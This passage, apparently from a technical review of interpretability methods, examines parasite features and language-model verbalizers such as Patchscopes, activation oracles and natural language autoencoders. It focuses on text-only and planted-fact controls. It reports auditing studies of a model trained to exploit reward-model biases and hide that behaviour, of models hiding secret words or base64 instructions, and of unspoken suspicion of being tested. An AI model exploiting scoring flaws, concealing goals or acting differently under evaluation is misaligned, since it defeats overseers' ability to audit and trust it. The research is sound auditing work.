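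That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. An ordinary swap along a direction requires rescaling the vector to length 1, which gives 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading sum of the first two units then also passes, because only one combination of hidden units affects the output of such a small network. This example therefore can't show whether the test is any good. The layer in GPT-2 is a better place to try it, because up to 768 independent combinations can affect its output.

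Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from GPT-2 are stronger. The swap in the feed-forward layer changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, in a model that solves about 92% of these problems, and they took this to mean that the method had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the work, so a component matters if swapping it removes nearly half the model's preference, even if the answer rarely changes. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that this tests only the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", which fits any model that returns answers. The two sides' positions were fairly close, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

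Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features. In general, a parasite feature's discriminative direction can affect the output, since the model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and its steering direction needn't be dormant, since plural subjects activate it all the time. Discarding the part of the direction that the model ignores may therefore not reveal anything. Makelov and colleagues had recommended the residual stream as a safer place to look, because everything the model computes at a position passes through it, but Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features there.

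Wu and colleagues' defence explains how a genuine direction can overlap with a region that later weights ignore, but it doesn't cover the gender example, because the model's sentences show that gender doesn't determine the verb. The carry example is harder to settle, because the model's answers are the same whether it has a carry variable or adds in some other way.

### Cheap by every measure

None of the measures of decoder complexity would detect a parasite feature. The edit takes one weighted sum and one addition of a scaled vector. In a model with 768 activations per layer, the two vectors r and w contain 1,536 numbers, or about 49,000 bits at full precision. Four hundred sentence pairs were enough to learn the gender map. A map of the same kind for genuine verb agreement is equally complex, so no limit on complexity could allow the genuine map and exclude the parasite.

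Aaronson's rule about weak translators doesn't help either. A linear map of this kind is far too weak to work out a subject's gender from the text or to add two numbers, so the network does nearly all the computing. In addition, the network separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and it has a direction that shifts the answer by ten. The map adds the connection between them, which in the simplest case is a single number, λ. But the claim about the algorithm is about that connection, since a carry variable is one whose value changes the tens digit.

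Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, proved that when each concept has its own known block of coordinates, reordering coordinates and re-expressing them within a block preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any other invertible map, such as one that mixes gender with number, breaks at least one of these abstractions. But researchers can't use the theorem to screen maps in practice, because they use alignment maps when they don't know the blocks.

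### Looking for the connection in the network

More informative tests look for the connection without the map's edits, for example by checking whether the property changes the activations along the steering direction in ordinary runs. In the table above it doesn't, since n is −½ for both the man and the woman.

Makelov and colleagues also traced the parts of the network on either side of their residual-stream direction. Other researchers had already found that the attention heads that write to it steer the model away from the repeated name. The direction closely resembles the one to which the later heads that copy the right name are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with around 0.03 for unrelated vectors. This is much better evidence than a successful swap, but it requires already knowing a good deal about the network.

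Trying the map on absurd algorithms is easier and needs no such knowledge, but it tests the kind of map rather than the particular result. A network could contain a genuine carry even if the same kind of map also connects that carry to a change of three. Checking for edited activations unlike any the model normally produces can miss a parasite feature, because the edited activations may resemble those produced by other inputs, such as plural subjects.

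Sutter and colleagues expect parasite features to be common, but addition is their only example of one that looks like a plausible algorithm. They don't explain why rotations did as well as the more flexible maps in GPT2-medium. They also have no general definition of when two directions are causally independent, though they offer two conditions and think either is generally sufficient. The first is that the properties are unrelated, as gender and verb number are. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point at which steering takes effect. They suspect that the same problem affects probes whose directions researchers use for steering, but they haven't tested this.

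## Language models used as decoders of other language models

Some researchers decode one language model with another, which is a far larger decoding map than the two vectors a parasite feature needs. The decoding model, called the verbalizer, receives activations from the target model and describes them in words or answers questions about them. The two models often have the same number of weights, so the verbalizer could carry out almost any computation that the target could. It also learned a lot about the world in its own training. If the target reads about the United States and the verbalizer answers "dollar" when asked about the currency, either model could have inferred the currency from the country.

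Codelengths offer little protection against this, since they don't count what a decoder learned in advance.

### Putting an activation into a sentence

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute an activation vector for each token at each layer. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a way to put such a vector into words. A researcher runs the target model on a text and copies the vector for one token at one layer. The researcher then runs the verbalizer model on an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", replaces one of the verbalizer's vectors with the copied one, and lets the verbalizer finish the sentence. Several earlier techniques are special cases of this method, with particular choices of text, position, model and layer for the target and the verbalizer. SelfIE (2024) works in much the same way. Patchscopes needs no training if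 the target and the verbalizer are copies of one model. Otherwise a researcher has to fit a map that converts one model's vectors into the other's.

Latent interpretation tuning trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues explain that each training example combines activations, a question and an answer. The activations come from running the target on a prompt that gives it a known attribute, such as a persona. A commercial language model writes the prompt, the question and the answer. This training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, which gives the verbalizer a kind of input it was not trained on. The tuned verbalizer also receives the vectors for all the tokens in a text, whereas Patchscopes usually passes on just one.

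### Questions that the text already answers

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a verbalizer's answers about a target model's activations contain anything that the input text doesn't. They call information privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, then repeated the experiment with Ministral 8B.

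Their benchmark came from earlier papers on verbalizers. It has six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The target reads a text that mentions the country or athlete, and the verbalizer answers from the activations. Li and colleagues added a baseline, in which the same language model gets the original text and the question but no activations. These are the shares of right answers, averaged over the six kinds of question:

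| Model | Text only | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question, one for each layer of the verbalizer where the activation was inserted, and the question counted as right if any attempt was. Its score is also unstable, since a rerun of the same tests in a different order gave 0.49 for Llama instead of 0.38. The tuned verbalizer did better than the text-only model on some kinds of question (0.84 against 0.76 for athletes' sports) and worse on others (0.45 against 0.58 for the country a dish comes from).

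This comparison shows that a model can do well on the benchmark without the target, so a high score is no reason to credit the target. The verbalizer still needs the activations to learn which country the text is about, because it never sees the text. But it may need nothing else from them, because it can supply the currency itself, just as the lookup table on network A recovered two bits and supplied their XOR.

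### Rebuilding the input

If a network keeps its inputs distinct, its activations determine the text, but recovering the text may still not be possible in practice. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a passage from its activations at layer 15. They tested it on the benchmark's texts, which weren't in the training data. Given the activations for every token, it scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. With only the last token's activation, the best model scored 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

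Next, Li and colleagues gave the rebuilt texts to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the benchmark questions. Using texts rebuilt from all the activations, it answered 64% correctly on average, the same as the tuned verbalizer. When both methods read a single layer, the tuned verbalizer scored higher on two of the six kinds of question, athletes' sports (0.83 against 0.76) and positions (0.68 against 0.58), although Li and colleagues write that the two-step method always wins in this setting.

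A verbalizer might answer correctly by reporting something the target worked out, or by recovering the text and answering the question itself, which researchers call text inversion. The experiment separates these two methods and shows that text inversion is possible and nearly sufficient on this benchmark, but not that verbalizers use it.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to rebuild the text from an activation and a separate frozen model to answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. The paper reports gains over the strongest competing method of up to 17.1 points on the gist of a text and 9.3 points on details. This design at least makes it clear which model does what, because the second model never receives an activation. But the answers can only be about what the rebuilt text contains, which is of limited use to someone who already has the original.

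### Facts that only one model has learned

In the experiments so far, the target and the verbalizer had the same knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore made up 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the target further on 500 short biographies and interviews per person, and left these out of the verbalizer's training. There were three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is invented, including a person named Thexyx Wyryx from a country called Lumina. The target then read only "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer had to give the attributes. These are the shares of right answers for the country, with Llama:

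| Facts that the target learned | Text only | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The tuned verbalizer recovered the name from the target's activations and supplied the country that people with such names usually come from, whatever the target had learned. The first row alone, where it was right twice as often as the text-only model, would therefore be misleading. When the researchers used activations from the target with shuffled facts but marked the answers against the original facts, the tuned verbalizer scored 0.94.

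The text-only model could presumably have guessed as well, but its answers tended to be long, and the researchers counted only the first 20 tokens. So a verbalizer can beat a text-only baseline just by being brief. Patchscopes has a different advantage, which is that it gets many guesses. With the shuffled facts, it scored 0.24 on favourite sports and 0.27 on board games, while a text-only model given as many attempts scored 0.19 on both.

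On the invented facts, both verbalizers scored zero for all six attributes, although the target had learned them. When prompted directly, the target completed between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute.

In the last experiments, the verbalizer also learned an invented world, this time with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. When it read a target that had learned the same world, the tuned version averaged 0.24 over the six attributes and Patchscopes 0.35. When it read an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on these people, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero on the ordinary Llama. Much of the score in both cases could come from guessing, since there were so few possible values, but the scores were no lower for the ordinary Llama.

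### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested whether broader training makes verbalizers better at reading a target. Their oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of additional trained weights. To insert an activation v at a token where the oracle's own activation is h, they rescale v to the length of h and add it:

h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the target had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. This prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text, but it also trains the oracle to do something close to text inversion.

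The target models had been trained further on new facts that the oracle hadn't seen and that weren't in the input text. One test used a rebuilt version of the shuffled test with 100 made-up people. On three openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% for a fully trained one. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, though the additional training tasks made no clear difference there. Always guessing the same value would usually score about 3% to 5%, because a given value often applied to only three to five of the 100 people. The trained oracles therefore probably extracted some information that existed only in the target's weights, although they missed most of it.

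Some of the information the verbalizers missed may not have been in the activations they read. Karvonen and colleagues report that linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. Their targets answered over 80% of open questions about the made-up people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. A target that has read only "My name is" and a name may not have retrieved that person's favourite food. The zeros in Li and colleagues' experiment are therefore weaker evidence against verbalizers than the 0.94, which missing information can't explain.

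Another test used 20 copies of one model, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best of the other methods that look inside the model. In a third test, the target received hidden instructions written in base64, and the oracle scored 59%, against 52%. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of these secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. That seems wrong for the hidden instructions, because base64 is a public encoding that needs no key, so an oracle that recovered the prompt could decode them itself.

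*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies text inversion as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, because a model that reconstructs the text and answers from it can match an ideal oracle. The paper's improved recipe uses activations from several layers and positions, inserts them more strongly, and trains on text the target model wrote. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer of a 27-billion-weight model for up to 2,048 tokens. More activations give the oracle more information about the target's state, but also a fuller copy of the text, so a text-only baseline becomes more important as oracles improve.

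Decoders can also give answers so vague that they would fit any target, and no control can help with these. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

A question can also suggest its own answer. Li and colleagues found that adding a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a false label, easily changed what the verbalizer reported. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their verbalizer writes a free-form description of one activation vector, and a second language model, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to reproduce the vector.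 The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. The versions for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer first trained on summaries of the input text that another model wrote without seeing the activations, and this stage alone typically gave 0.3 to 0.4. So a good part of the final score may need little more than a summary of the text. They acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of the descriptions, and they use the tests only to compare versions of their own method.

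The reward does not require a description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released system by using the reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the right description above the same description with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

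Verbalizers of this kind can be wrong about most of what they state. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes one trained on a model with 160 million weights. Only 6% of the context words it stated were true of the text. The figure rose to 44% when researchers trained the target model to make its activations easier to decode, but this changes the network under study, as training with random rewards does.

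Anthropic's team also tested the verbalizer on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score a model's answers. The model had learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it did so. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned such biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. Automated auditors that used the descriptions could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data.

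The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the planted study, so its own weights already contained the study. Li and colleagues' last experiment shows that such a verbalizer can output what it has learned even when the target model lacks that information. The natural control is to apply this verbalizer to activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and count how often its outputs still mention the study. There is some evidence that the activations did matter, because the outputs of verbalizers for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of biased scoring, which earlier work had found only in the middle layers. The finding is useful to an auditor whichever model supplied it, since the verbalizer inherited its knowledge from the model under investigation, but it is much weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains.

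### Letting the decoder be powerful

The usual remedy for an overly powerful decoder is to weaken it, but this isn't possible if the decoder has to write English. Defenders of such decoders, called verbalizers, argue that their power does no harm if their answers are checked against facts that could only have come from the target model.

The secret words show why this works. Suppose 20 targets read the same prompt and each has a different secret word. A decoder that recovers only the prompt text from the activations gets the same information from every target. If it names one word per answer, its average score over the 20 targets can't exceed 1 in 20, or 5%, even if it knows the full list of words. The oracle scored 21%, well above this limit. The limit is the same for a lookup table, a linear probe and a trillion-weight language model, so the argument doesn't require choosing a family of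 decoders or a measure of complexity.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same design. It runs one text through three versions of a model with different secret words and applies the same verbalizer to each. The verbalizer gave three different answers, which text inversion can't explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also counts false alarms, where the verbalizer mentions a secret word when reading a model that has a different one. These were rare for most words, but in one model family "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets. Without this count, the verbalizer would have seemed especially good at detecting "book".

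This kind of check needs a text-only baseline. Denamganaï points out that a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. The baseline must have the same number of attempts and answer in the same form, or it will lose for irrelevant reasons, as it did in the test with made-up people.

It also needs a second target. The target as it was before the facts were planted is a better choice than an untrained network, because its activations are much like those of the final target. A verbalizer that has learned to read a trained model would probably write nonsense about an untrained network's activations, and that would show only that it hadn't been trained on such activations. Using the untrained network would require training a new verbalizer on it. The untrained baseline that Karvonen and colleagues report leaves the oracle untrained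 and keeps the target, so it measures what training added to the oracle.

The planted facts must be arbitrary, so that general knowledge doesn't help, and the verbalizer must not have learned them. There must also be independent evidence that the facts are present in the activations. Otherwise, if the verbalizer fails to report a fact, that could mean either that it can't read the fact or that the fact isn't there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Because of such blind spots, even a generally good oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

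A verbalizer from a different model family might be a simpler way to keep the two models' knowledge apart, but it can be less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored 0.00 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for Llama reading its own, though they allow that better training might help. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) got better results with a shared outside decoder, which was competitive on the general meaning of a text but weaker on precise facts. It attributes this weakness to same-family decoders having a more compatible activation space. The gap on facts would also be expected if same-family decoders were filling in answers from knowledge they share with the target.

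A verbalizer could score perfectly on planted facts by inferring some of them itself. Suppose the secret word is "ocean", and the target's activations contain only the hints it is about to give, such as "salty" and "waves". The verbalizer could work out the word from these hints. The information would have come from the target, and the 5% limit would correctly rule out guessing, but the verbalizer would have made the final inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their verbalizer could in principle infer more than an activation encodes. One could test for this by checking whether a much weaker reader, such as a linear probe, also finds the word.

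Researchers often can't plant the claims that auditors care most about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of the transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%. Making the test prompts more realistic usually made the signs less common and never made them more common. These comparisons vary the model's situation, so they show that the verbalizer's descriptions respond to something real, but nobody can check directly whether the model suspected a test. Šekrst and Geld note that a state that merely registered artificial wording or a familiar benchmark format would have produced the same results.
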